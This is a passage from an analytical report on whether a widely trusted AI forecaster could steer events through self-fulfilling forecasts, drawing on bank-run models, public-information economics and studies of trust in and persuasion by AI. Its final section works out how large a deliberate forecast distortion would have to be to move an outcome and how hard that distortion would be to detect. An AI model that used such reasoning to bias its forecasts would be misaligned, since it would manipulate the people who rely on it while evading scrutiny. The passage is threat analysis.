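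The label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6, so the true effect could be zero or fairly large. A five-point increase would be valuable, as it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But it would close only a small part of the gap of more than 27 points between the low-risk and high-risk groups. A randomised trial of a different early-warning system, in 73 schools in the Midwest, also found little effect after a year. Chronic absence fell slightly, but suspensions and low grades did not.

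The Wisconsin estimate covers only the roughly two-thirds of school districts that looked at the scores at least once a year, so lack of reach does not explain the result. A more likely explanation is that schools did not know what to do with the scores. The department recommended that they attend to high-risk pupils first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave them no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores. Nobody systematically recorded how schools responded, which makes it hard to learn what worked.

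Perdomo and colleagues think the main obstacle is a shortage of measures that reliably keep pupils in school. Many causes of dropping out are beyond a counsellor's control. In Wisconsin, pupils at risk are concentrated in poor urban districts, and five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all dropouts.

They also tested whether more accurate predictions would help. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district. Each model picked out the 11% of pupils it rated most at risk. Of those chosen by the first model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen by the second. The first model was more accurate, but both found pupils who needed help. If schools could raise each chosen pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, they would gain about as many extra graduates with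 either group.

Greater accuracy therefore matters most when the people who receive a forecast can do something effective about it. A farmer who believes the rains will be late can plant less land, and a lender who believes a company will fail can refuse the next loan. A school counsellor who learns that a pupil will probably drop out may have no comparable option. Even if an AI system predicted dropout almost perfectly, most of the pupils it flagged would still drop out, because schools would have no reliable way to prevent it.

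## Whether one forecast seen by everyone has more force

A school counsellor who sees a forecast that a pupil will probably drop out gains nothing from knowing who else has seen it. But when a bank depositor hears that her bank will fail, what she should do depends on what the other depositors have heard and how they will react. In such cases, a large audience can make a forecast come true that would have been wrong with a small one.

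### Merton's bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) told a parable about the Last National Bank, which was flourishing in 1932 until a rumour spread that it was insolvent. Factory workers queued to withdraw their money. The queue alarmed other depositors, who joined it, and within two days the bank was insolvent. Without the rumour, it would have survived for many years.

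The depositors may be acting sensibly. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once, and anyone who waits while others withdraw may lose her savings. Merton added that the prophet will cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along. A forecaster who had announced the failure in advance would likewise have a perfect score on that question.

To see why the size of the audience matters, suppose a bank has 100 depositors with equal balances. Ten need their money this week whatever happens, and ten will never withdraw. The other 80 will each withdraw if they think the bank is likely enough to fail, with thresholds spread evenly from 30% to 50%. The bank can raise enough cash to repay between 20 and 80 depositors, with every number in that range equally likely. Depositors who see the forecast believe it fully, and the rest assume the bank is safe.

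If everyone sees the forecast, raising it from 30% to 50% increases withdrawals from 10 to 90 and the chance of failure from 0% to 100%. Outcome sensitivity therefore averages 5 over that range. The table shows what happens with smaller audiences.

| Share of depositors who see the forecast | Withdrawals after a forecast of 100% | Chance of failure that results | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
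| 10% | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 34 | 23% | 0% |
| 50% | 50 | 50% | 0% and 50% |
| 70% | 66 | 77% | 0%, 43% and 77% |
| 100% | 90 | 100% | 0%, 38% and 100% |

When fewer than half of the depositors see the forecast, only a forecast of survival comes true. When everyone sees it, whichever forecast is published comes true, whether it says the bank will survive or fail. Someone who measured the forecast's effect when 10% of depositors see it would find none, and could not tell from that result what happens when 70% see it.

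Institutions can remove the second outcome. Merton set his parable before the US federal government insured bank deposits. Suppose insurance covers 60 of the 80 wavering depositors, so those 60 have no reason to run. Even if everyone sees and believes a forecast of 100%, only 30 people withdraw and the chance of failure is 17%, so a forecast of survival is again the only self-consistent one.

Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, tested whether a public forecast can determine which of two possible outcomes occurs. Economists call an event a "sunspot" if it has no direct effect on the economy but can still coordinate what people expect. In a laboratory game about bank runs, the sunspot was a series of random public announcements that predicted how many depositors would withdraw. Waiting paid more than withdrawing only if enough depositors waited, and the researchers varied how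 many were enough.

In theory, players could have followed the announcements in every version of the game, because each player does best to follow them if everyone else does. Arifovic and Jiang found that players responded strongly only in the version where they were most uncertain about what the others would do.

This partly supports the proponents, since forecasts with no accuracy influenced the outcome when everyone saw them. It also limits their case, because even when two outcomes are possible, a forecast may have little effect if people already have a firm idea of what others will do. A forecaster would have more influence over a bank already subject to rumours than over one nobody had doubted.

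### Why people rely on what others have seen

In many settings, people want to be right but also to stay close to what everyone else does. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled how this affects the weight people give to a public forecast.

Suppose a fund manager has to put a value on a company. Her employer judges her partly on how close she comes to the true value and partly on how close she is to other managers' valuations. The number *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the second motive matters. Her best choice is:

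valuation = (1 − *r*) × the true value she expects + *r* × the average valuation she expects

She has a private estimate and has also seen a public forecast, which she knows every other manager has seen. If the public forecast has precision *α* and each private estimate has precision *β*, Morris and Shin show that she should give the public forecast this weight:

weight = *α* / (*α* + *β*(1 − *r*))

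When *r* is 0, this is the same formula as for the farmer who combined a monsoon forecast with her own expectations. As *r* rises, the manager relies more on the public forecast, even though it is no more accurate.

Suppose the public forecast values the company at £100 million, one manager's private estimate is £80 million, and the two are equally precise. Her best guess at the true value is £90 million. She can't see the other managers' private estimates, but she expects them to centre on the true value, so she puts their average at £90 million too. The others will combine their estimates with the same public forecast, so she expects their average guess to be £95 million. She expects them, on average, to predict an average guess of £97.5 million. Each further step of guessing what others expect halves the remaining distance to the public forecast.

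If *r* is 0.8 and she follows all these steps, she chooses £96.7 million, giving the public forecast a weight of 0.83. Few people reason through endless steps, but most of the increase in weight comes from the first. A manager who asked only what the others would guess would choose £94 million, a weight of 0.70.

| Precision of the public forecast | Weight when *r* = 0 | Weight when *r* = 0.5 | Weight when *r* = 0.8 |
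|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of a private estimate's | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Equal to a private estimate's | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Ten times a private estimate's | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In this model, the motive to match others nearly quadruples the weight people give a poor forecast but adds little to the weight they give an excellent one, which they would mostly follow anyway. Being public therefore increases a mediocre forecaster's influence more than a near-infallible one's. Proponents can't simply add the effect of a shared audience to the effect of great accuracy, because both raise the same weight.

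Experimental evidence supports the direction of the effect. In *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2025), people played a game in which the best action was a weighted average of the true state and what they expected others to do. On average, players put more weight on the public signal, which everyone saw, than on their private one, and the gap grew as matching others became more important.

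Morris and Shin's model has only one equilibrium, whatever the values of *r*, *α* and *β*. If the public forecast is £10 million too high, the average valuation rises by £8.3 million when the weight on it is 0.83 and by £9.8 million when the weight is 0.98, but never by the full £10 million. The response slope therefore stays below 1, so a forecaster trying to predict the average valuation would have only one self-consistent forecast, the company's true value. The model shows that people can rely too heavily on a public forecast, but it doesn't show that a forecaster can choose between outcomes.

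That requires a choice more like the depositor's. Morris and Shin discuss games in which each person has two options and there would be several equilibria if everyone knew the facts. Only one equilibrium remains if people's private information is accurate enough compared with the public information. Depositors who each know something reliable about their bank are therefore harder to sway with an announcement. A very accurate public forecaster could make them easier to sway, because its forecasts would be far more precise than anything they knew privately. This is a better argument for the proponents than the extra weight in the table, but it applies only where people face choices like the depositor's.

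### Svensson's reply

Morris and Shin also concluded that making a public forecast more precise can leave people worse off on average, because they rely on it too heavily and spread its errors. This conclusion attracted more attention than the weights did, and many readers took it as a warning to central banks to publish less.

Svensson's (2006) comment, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that more precise public information does harm only in unusual conditions, when *α*/*β* is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*), which is never more than one-eighth. The public forecast's typical error would therefore have to be at least 2.8 times that of a single person's private estimate. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on analysing the economy than any individual.

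Morris, Shin and Tong accepted his conclusions in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*. They pointed out that whether to publish a forecast at all is a different question from whether to improve one. When *r* is close to 1, publishing a forecast is better than publishing nothing only if the forecast is at least almost as precise as people's private estimates.

A near-infallible forecaster would easily meet either standard. But Svensson's argument was about whether public information helps people, and he agreed that people give it extra weight. His argument also assumes that the forecaster's errors are random. A forecaster that chose its errors could still use that extra weight to push people's actions in a particular direction.

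### Options, central banks and traffic

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied the Chicago options exchange and argued that traders' shared use of the Black-Scholes formula helped make it accurate. MacKenzie calls this kind of effect "Barnesian performativity", which the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists among the later names for Merton's idea.

The close fit ended after the stock market crash of October 1987, when traders began charging more than the formula implied for options that pay out when share prices plunge. The formula assumes that prices move smoothly, and the crash had shown how much sellers of such options could lose when prices fall suddenly.

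A depositor who joins a bank run has made the right choice if everyone else runs too, but a trader who sells protection against a crash too cheaply will lose money when the crash comes, even if every other trader charged the same price. The shared formula could therefore hold prices in place only until events made it expensive to follow.

Central banks publish some of the most closely watched forecasts, but it is hard to tell how much of their influence comes from forecasting. Morris and colleagues quote the economist Alan Blinder, who noted that central banks generally control only the overnight interest rate, which matters directly to almost no important transaction. Monetary policy works mainly by changing what markets expect. If a central bank raises its inflation forecast and bond yields rise, traders may believe the forecast, or they may expect the bank to raise interest rates soon.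 An AI forecaster with no power over interest rates could influence traders only through their belief in its forecasts.

Official statistics are a cleaner test, because the offices that publish them do not set interest rates. According to Morris and Shin, Australia began to publish its trade figures quarterly instead of monthly because noise in the monthly figures was thought to make financial markets too volatile. They also cite claims that flawed earnings data caused unjustifiably tight credit in Britain in 1998. Both examples are anecdotes, and they involve past data rather than forecasts, but they suggest that a widely watched number can have real effects even if its publisher cannot act on it.

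Influence can also make it harder for a forecaster to learn. Central banks watch markets for clues about the economy, but Morris and colleagues warn that the more a bank shapes the market's beliefs, the more it will "see merely its own reflection". If the fund managers give the forecast a weight of 0.83, a forecaster that keeps publishing their last average valuation removes a sixth of its error each round. At a weight of 0.98, it needs about 35 rounds to halve the error.

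A traffic forecast is more likely to be wrong when more drivers see it. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a coast road and an inland road, and the coast road stays clear if fewer than 600 of them use it. Normally, 400 do. An app forecasts that the coast road will be clear, and every inland driver who sees the forecast switches. If 10% of drivers use the app, 60 switch and the forecast is correct. If half use it, 300 switch, the road fills up and the forecast is wrong.

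A traffic app that everyone uses can still be accurate if it allows for drivers' reactions. But forecasting heavier traffic makes the actual traffic lighter, so if traffic responds continuously to the forecast, exactly one forecast will come true after drivers react to it, however many people see it.

Drivers also have reason to rely less on a forecast that everyone else has seen. When Morris and Shin changed their model so that people wanted to differ from one another, people gave the public forecast less weight relative to their private information. If the two are equally precise, a motive to differ with a strength of 0.8 lowers the public forecast's share of the total weight from 0.50 to 0.36.

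The app would have more control if it told different drivers different things, for example by sending half of them down each road. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a similar result from a model of online platforms, in which a company has more power over people's behaviour if it can personalise its predictions. A single forecast seen by everyone may therefore be a poor way to steer people who want to act differently from one another.

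### When forecasters compete

A single AI forecaster might never reach everyone, because rivals would compete with it. Morgenstern noticed in 1928 that a forecast has more effect when it comes from a monopoly than when it is one of several. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same point about traffic apps. If a rival enters the market, each app has fewer users and therefore less effect on the roads.

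Hardt and colleagues proposed a measure for this called performative power, the largest average change in people's behaviour that a company could cause by changing its algorithm. In their model, people put effort into improving how an algorithm rates them. A monopoly has the most power, because people will put in as much effort as the service is worth to them. If two companies offer identical services, neither has any power, because people can leave whichever one demands more effort. Similarly, in economics, price competition between two sellers of identical goods is enough to eliminate all profit.

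The result depends on people being able to switch without caring what others use. That assumption is reasonable for someone choosing a video service, but less so for a depositor. She can stop reading a forecaster she distrusts, but if other depositors still follow it, she has to take its forecasts into account. Competition therefore gives the least protection when a shared forecast is most powerful.

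Search engines give an idea of how large this power can be. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomised experiment that used a browser extension to measure how a search result's position affects clicks. Consistently moving the top result down could change its traffic by as much as 66%.

They then estimate how much of a website's search traffic Google could influence. In their example, 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is one of the top two results. If moving the site down affects about 53% of those visits, Google can influence roughly 30% of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

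That is much larger than the effects of polls, but the mechanism is different. A search ranking predicts what the user wants and also determines what she sees first. She can click on the top result without believing anything new, and a poor choice wastes only a few seconds. A published probability doesn't have this advantage, but an AI assistant might if it forecast which supplier was likely to fail and also decided which suppliers a buyer saw.

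### Would several AI forecasters be rivals?

Alexander expects prediction markets to prevent any one AI system from becoming the sole authority. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI forecasters may disagree because of company bias, government interference or their training data. People could then trust whichever system wins money from the others, or use the market price. Because AI labour is cheap, he thinks hundreds of AI agents could bet on each question.

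This would reduce the power of any single company, but just as many people would see the same forecast, because the competing forecasters would together produce one market price. Alexander values prediction markets partly because they are "canonical", meaning that everyone can accept the same figure. For depositors, a canonical market price is the kind of forecast that can start a run.

Rival forecasters help more if people use different ones and their forecasts disagree. Suppose the depositors in the earlier example are split equally between three AI systems. If only one system forecasts failure, a third of the depositors see that forecast, the bank has about a 28% chance of failing, and the forecast is probably wrong. If all three forecast failure, the bank fails.

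AI systems might agree because they converge on a shared optimal algorithm, as Alexander expects. They are also usually built on a leading general model such as ChatGPT or Claude, so two competing products may use the same one. When he asked two companies' systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, they gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%. For a US-China treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, they gave 1% and 2.2%. Both systems may be right, or both may have made the same mistake. A human superforecaster gave a similar answer to the question about colds, which is mild evidence against a mistake peculiar to AI, but two unresolved questions can't show which explanation is correct.

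Adding more AI systems improves a forecast little if their errors are similar. Averaging 100 forecasters with independent errors of equal size cuts the mean squared error by 99%. If the correlation between each pair's errors is 0.8, averaging cuts it by only about 20%. Hundreds of AI agents betting in a market could therefore provide only slightly more information than one agent.

People's own judgement might not correct a shared error either. Morris and colleagues give an example in which a central bank can publish either of two estimates. The more precise one has half the error variance but contains a flaw that also affects people's private information. With one set of values, publishing it raises the mean squared error of people's actions from 0.35 to 0.39. Svensson replied that publishing the more precise estimate helps if the shared flaw is weaker, which he considered more realistic.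 The problem could still be serious if people formed their "private" views by asking a chatbot built on the same model as the public forecaster.

Even forecasters with nothing in common may end up agreeing. Suppose 70% of depositors follow a large forecaster, which announces that the bank will fail, and the rest follow a smaller rival. If the rival forecasts survival, it will be wrong 77% of the time. If it also forecasts failure, the remaining depositors run, the bank is certain to fail, and both forecasters are right. A rival whose only aim is accuracy therefore has a reason to copy the large forecaster. It would act as a check only if it published first, or if enough people followed it to keep the bank open.

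### Where a shared forecast matters most

How much a wider audience adds depends mainly on whether people gain from doing what others do.

| What people gain from | Examples | Effect of a wider audience |
|---|---|---|
| Matching others | Bank runs, investment in a start-up that needs many backers | Strengthens the forecast and may make a second outcome self-consistent |
| Differing from others | Choice of road, firms deciding how much of the same product to make | Makes a simple forecast more likely to defeat itself |
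| Neither | Dressing for the weather, helping a pupil to graduate, most clicks on search results | Increases the number of people affected but not each person's response |

*Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) finds that, in a broad class of economic models, people respond more to public information when they want to match others, and the economy as a whole becomes more volatile.

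Two-party elections mostly belong in the last row. Some voters follow the bandwagon or grow complacent, but most people's reasons for preferring a candidate don't depend on what other voters do. A teacher's expectations of one pupil belong in that row too. Most of the sceptics' measurements therefore come from settings where a wider audience should add little to a forecast's effect, and proponents can't assume that elections in general behave like bank runs.

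Some situations combine both motives. In a collective-risk problem, such as preparing for a pandemic, a group avoids disaster only if enough people contribute. People may hold back because they expect others to do plenty, or because they expect others to do so little that helping seems pointless. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) models such a group, whose members decide whether to trust a forecaster based on its past accuracy. In this model, searching for forecasts that are both stable and accurate is likely to lead to the worst outcome for the group.

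The strength of each motive can also change. Morris and Shin quote the economist Paul Krugman, who suggested in 2001 that companies were starting to make investment decisions as nervously as financial traders do, which would make real investment vulnerable to self-fulfilling pessimism. If he was right, a recession forecast would have more force than it once did, even with the same accuracy and audience.

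## Whether people and institutions would defer to an AI forecaster

People can believe a forecast without acting on it. A company director who reads that a recession is 90% likely may still build a new factory because she has already signed the contracts. In the formula for the response slope, belief determines the weight, and people's willingness and ability to act on their beliefs determine much of the outcome sensitivity.

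The director could also delegate the decision by letting software cancel orders whenever the forecast chance of a recession passes 80%. The forecast would then take effect whether or not she believed it that day. Most experiments on trust in AI measure belief, so they provide less evidence about whether people would act on a forecast, and very little about whether they would delegate decisions in this way.

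### Aversion and appreciation

Before language models became common, psychologists had reached two apparently opposite conclusions about how people treat algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

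Some participants first watched 15 of the model's forecasts and their results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts for the next ten students or on the model's. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies, but people who had seen its forecasts and results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform a human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after both make the same mistake.

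A near-infallible forecaster would make few mistakes for people to see, so this result applies less to it than to an ordinary model. But when a calibrated forecaster gives events a 90% chance, about one in ten will not happen, and people may remember those forecasts and count them as mistakes.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, pointed out that participants in the earlier studies who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a human forecaster. In one of their own experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the estimate if told it came from an algorithm, and 30% if told it came from other people. People also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting the popularity of songs.

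Even a weight of 0.45 was low, because the estimate averaged 415 people's guesses and the rational weight formula gives such an average far more weight than one person's guess.

The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithms less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. An AI forecaster might therefore influence expert officials less than the public, although officials' decisions often matter more.

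### Reliance on language models

Unlike statistical models, language models can explain and defend their advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied a language model's track record and measured how much people relied on it afterwards. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them. The researchers controlled whether the advice was right by telling the model which answer to argue for.

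In the third experiment, with 420 students, the adviser was either right on all four of the first questions or wrong on all four. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always gave the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only one line naming its answer. Only some learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

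| | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, a good record made people at least three times as likely to follow the adviser. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, and the ten-point gap in the second row could be due to chance. This matters because feedback on forecasts is often slow. People learn within a day whether a weather forecast was right, but may wait years to check one about a treaty. A public scoreboard could partly replace personal experience, though the experiment did not test whether people respond to a record they have only read about.

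A published probability is more like the one-line hint than the conversation, and even when the adviser had a perfect record, the hint changed only a quarter of answers. Sceptics can point to the three-quarters that stayed the same. Proponents can reply that the perfect record was only four answers long, yet it was enough to make a quarter of the students drop an answer they were almost sure of.

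In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a language model with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. The first time an adviser disagreed with them, people followed the language model 83% of the time and the human 50%. On the fifth question, they followed the language model 90% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions and 55% if it had been right on only two. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

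People therefore seem to trust a language model from the start and withdraw that trust when they see it fail. This helps an AI forecaster gain influence early but leaves less room for accuracy to increase that influence later. The questions in these experiments had known answers, so people may respond differently to forecasts.

In other settings, people give AI too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) asked 377 people whether the person in a photograph was over 21, then showed them an AI system's recommendation. The AI was right 76% of the time. People's accuracy rose from 62% before they saw its recommendation to 66% afterwards, less than a third of the improvement they would have made by copying it. They left their judgement unchanged 79% of the time, although in many of those cases they may already have agreed with the AI.

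Their beliefs help to explain this. On average, they were 74% confident in their own answers and thought the AI was right 68% of the time, although the AI was in fact more accurate than they were. People who overrate themselves may give little weight even to a far better forecaster.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports a small online game in which 69 people forecast a quantity relevant to running a city, received numerical advice and then revised their forecasts. When players saw recommendations from two AI sources, they gave roughly a third of the weight to their own first judgement and about two-thirds to the two sources combined. But when players had to take an extra step to get one source's advice, some never tried and others tried without success. Advice can therefore reach few people even when they would give it considerable weight.

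Their theoretical model also describes how a rival adviser could cancel out an AI forecast. Suppose a minister starts with an estimate of 50%, the AI says 80%, and she gives equal weight to her own estimate, the AI's and her adviser's. An adviser who wants her to stay at 50% can tell her 20%, which brings the average back to 50%. If she has not consulted the AI, she averages only her own estimate and the adviser's, and ends up at 35%. In this model, an AI that everyone consults is easier to offset than one that only some people consult, because the adviser knows what to correct for. The model assumes that the minister takes the adviser's figure at face value, but she might stop doing so once she notices that the adviser always pulls her away from the AI's forecast.

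### Persuasion by argument

AI systems can also change people's minds by arguing with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who included four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

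In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and AI raised it by 21.3p. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at forecasting elections, and Astral Codex Ten notes that they predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. The donations are some evidence against the prediction about persuasion, although giving up part of £1 is a small sacrifice.

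This kind of influence is different from trusting a forecaster because of its record, where people accept a number that later events can test. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of its claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when their partner said something false.

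Two AI systems can argue equally well for opposite sides of a policy, but they cannot both have excellent forecasting records if they keep giving opposite, near-certain answers. Persuasion also took a median of 14 minutes per person, whereas everyone can read the same published probability in seconds.

The effect of the AI's arguments also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. Jussim and Harber found similar fading in classrooms, but a forecast may still steer events if people believe it long enough to make an irreversible decision.

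A chatbot that explains its forecasts could combine both kinds of influence. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations changed 42% of answers, while one-line hints changed 17%. But if most of a forecaster's influence came from the conversation, a less accurate system that argued equally well could be nearly as influential.

### Judges and risk scores

Courts are a good place to test whether an institution defers to forecasts, because judges can see a risk score and still ignore it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received scores that estimated a defendant's risk of reoffending. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell,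 and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Judges overrode the scores most clearly for young defendants. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to offend again and still think he deserves a short sentence, so a more accurate score would not resolve the conflict.

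A company usually has less reason to act against a forecast it believes, but companies have also been slow to use algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms. Many did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors. The survey is too old to show what firms would do with a cheap and well-known AI forecaster.

### Alexander's reasons on both sides

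Scott Alexander gives several reasons in Astral Codex Ten why people might trust AI forecasters more than human ones, starting with convenience. A forecast from one AI system took him five minutes and cost $8 in credits, whereas a team of superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. People could therefore consult an AI about questions that nobody would hire a team to answer.

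He also thinks people will accept precise numbers from a machine. When a person gives a candidate an 11% chance of winning, critics complain that nobody could know this so exactly, but people have learned from science fiction to expect such figures from AI. An AI may also partly escape suspicions of political bias. Its reputation can spread in a way that an individual's cannot, because everyone can use the same AI but not everyone can hire Nate Silver, the best-known American election forecaster.

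An AI adviser does not profit from misleading its users, while traders on a prediction market may exploit a badly worded question. This advantage depends on who controls the AI, because a company that had bet on an outcome could have a motive to make its system mislead people about it.

Alexander expects well-run companies to ask AI forecasters how much a new product will earn, partly because their investors will ask too. An executive who ignored the forecast would have to justify herself if the product failed, so she might act on a forecast she only half believed.

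He is more doubtful about politics. Governments already adopt policies that no serious expert supports, and one more expert may not change that. Nearly everyone can also consult a capable AI on their phone, yet he sees intelligent people who work in technology, including some who build or invest in AI, post claims that a quick check with an AI would refute. He thinks deference might grow over many years, if AI systems make several very good predictions and people come to rely on them.

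His own behaviour supports the doubts. The AI systems he consulted gave the US-China treaty mentioned earlier very little chance, but the movement he belongs to had put its money and energy into achieving it. He admits he was briefly alarmed, but he decided that the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters had proved accurate, and he kept hoping for the treaty.

That was a reasonable argument, since AI experts have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have. But people can nearly always find something unusual about a question when they dislike the answer. If he and others had abandoned the campaign because of the forecast, they would probably have made the treaty even less likely, and so helped the forecast come true.

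### Deference without accuracy

People may also defer to a forecaster with no real ability. In 1990, Iben Browning, a consultant, predicted that a major earthquake was likely on the New Madrid fault in the central United States around 3 December. Seismologists rejected his reasoning, which relied on tidal forces. Schools in several states closed anyway, and no major earthquake occurred.

School officials could have closed schools even if they thought Browning's prediction was very unlikely to come true, because missing a day or two of class is a small loss compared with having children inside a collapsing building. People can therefore act on a disaster forecast they barely believe when precautions are easy. Browning still could not steer the outcome, because nothing people did in response could cause or prevent an earthquake. A similar forecast that a bank will fail could be far more dangerous,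 because withdrawing money is also an easy precaution and enough withdrawals can make the bank fail.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, found that some people defer to an AI's supposed predictions without any evidence that it can predict. They adapted Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment from philosophy. Participants could take two boxes or only Box B. Box A held $1. Participants were told that Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both, though no AI had actually made a prediction. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

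In the largest of their four studies, 42% to 45% of people took only Box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 15% when a random device had filled the box. On average, those who thought an AI was involved believed it was right about 62% of the time, although nobody had told them how accurate it was.

Someone who treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted should take only Box B if she thinks the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy was below that, although some individuals' estimates may have been above it. People who took both boxes rated the AI about as accurate as those who took one, so here too belief alone did not determine what people chose.

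Predictions by human experts also had this effect. In hypothetical scenarios, such as a job interview, 27% of choices followed the same pattern when an AI made the prediction and 37% when a human expert did, compared with 11% without a prediction. When Naito and Shirado repeated the game five times with Box B always empty, 31% of people still took only Box B in the last round.

### Delegation to software agents

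An organisation can give a forecast more weight without anyone trusting it more, by letting software agents act on it. In case B, the bank with an outcome sensitivity of 3, suppose everyone receives the forecast and gives it a weight of 0.2. The response slope is then 0.6. If agents that follow the forecast completely make a fifth of the decisions, and people make the rest with the same weight as before, the average weight rises to 0.36 and the slope to 1.08. The bank may then have more than one self-consistent forecast.

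Simple rules can also make the response more abrupt. Suppose many companies tell their agents to move cash out of any bank whose forecast chance of failing is above 40%. Raising the forecast from 39% to 41% would then trigger all the withdrawals at once. Delegation also removes the pause in which a finance director might notice that the forecast conflicts with what she knows about the bank.

The clearest evidence of such use comes from betting. The founder of an AI forecasting start-up told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is the founder's own account, but Alexander believes it. He says AI systems can find mispriced markets, make forecasts and bet automatically on hundreds of markets a week, and that similar systems have begun to compete for the same profits.

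An agent that bets automatically on a forecast gives it nearly full weight, but a bet on an election does not usually change who wins. The bets do change market prices, which other people read as forecasts, so automated betting can spread a forecast to more people. Delegation would steer events more if agents controlled loans, deposits or supplier orders, where acting on a forecast can help make it come true. Betting profits are not evidence that companies have delegated such decisions.

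An agent built on a language model might not automatically follow an AI forecast, either. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that language models, when asked to rate their trust in different advisers, rated human experts above algorithms. They also rated an adviser described as a language-model agent below one described simply as an algorithm. An agent may not act in line with such ratings when it has to choose, and its owner can override them with a fixed rule. The owner can also require a person to approve any large transaction, which again makes the forecast's influence depend partly on that person's judgement.

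## Whether a forecaster that must stay accurate could still choose outcomes

A forecast that everyone believes, or that software agents follow automatically, can have a large effect without giving the forecaster any choice. To steer events, a forecaster must be able to choose between at least two forecasts that would lead to different outcomes, but if it also has to be right, there may be only one forecast it can publish.

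### What it costs to move an outcome

If only one forecast is self-consistent, the forecaster can still move the outcome by publishing a different figure, but that figure will be wrong. The size of the error follows from the definition of the response slope. This calculation is original to this report.

Call the slope *s*, and assume that it is constant and lies between 0 and 1. To move the outcome by Δ points, the forecaster must shift its forecast by Δ/*s* points from the self-consistent figure. The outcome follows by only Δ points, which leaves this error:

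error = Δ/*s* − Δ = Δ(1 − *s*)/*s*

The table shows how large an error a forecaster would have to make to move an outcome by one point. The last column estimates how many forecasts with that error, about events with a chance near 50%, someone would have to check to distinguish the error from luck (by two standard errors).

| Response slope | Shift in the forecast | Error | Forecasts needed to expose it |
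|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 16.7 points | 15.7 points | About 40 |
| 0.14 | 7.1 points | 6.1 points | About 270 |
| 0.5 | 2 points | 1 point | 10,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 points | 0.25 points | 160,000 |

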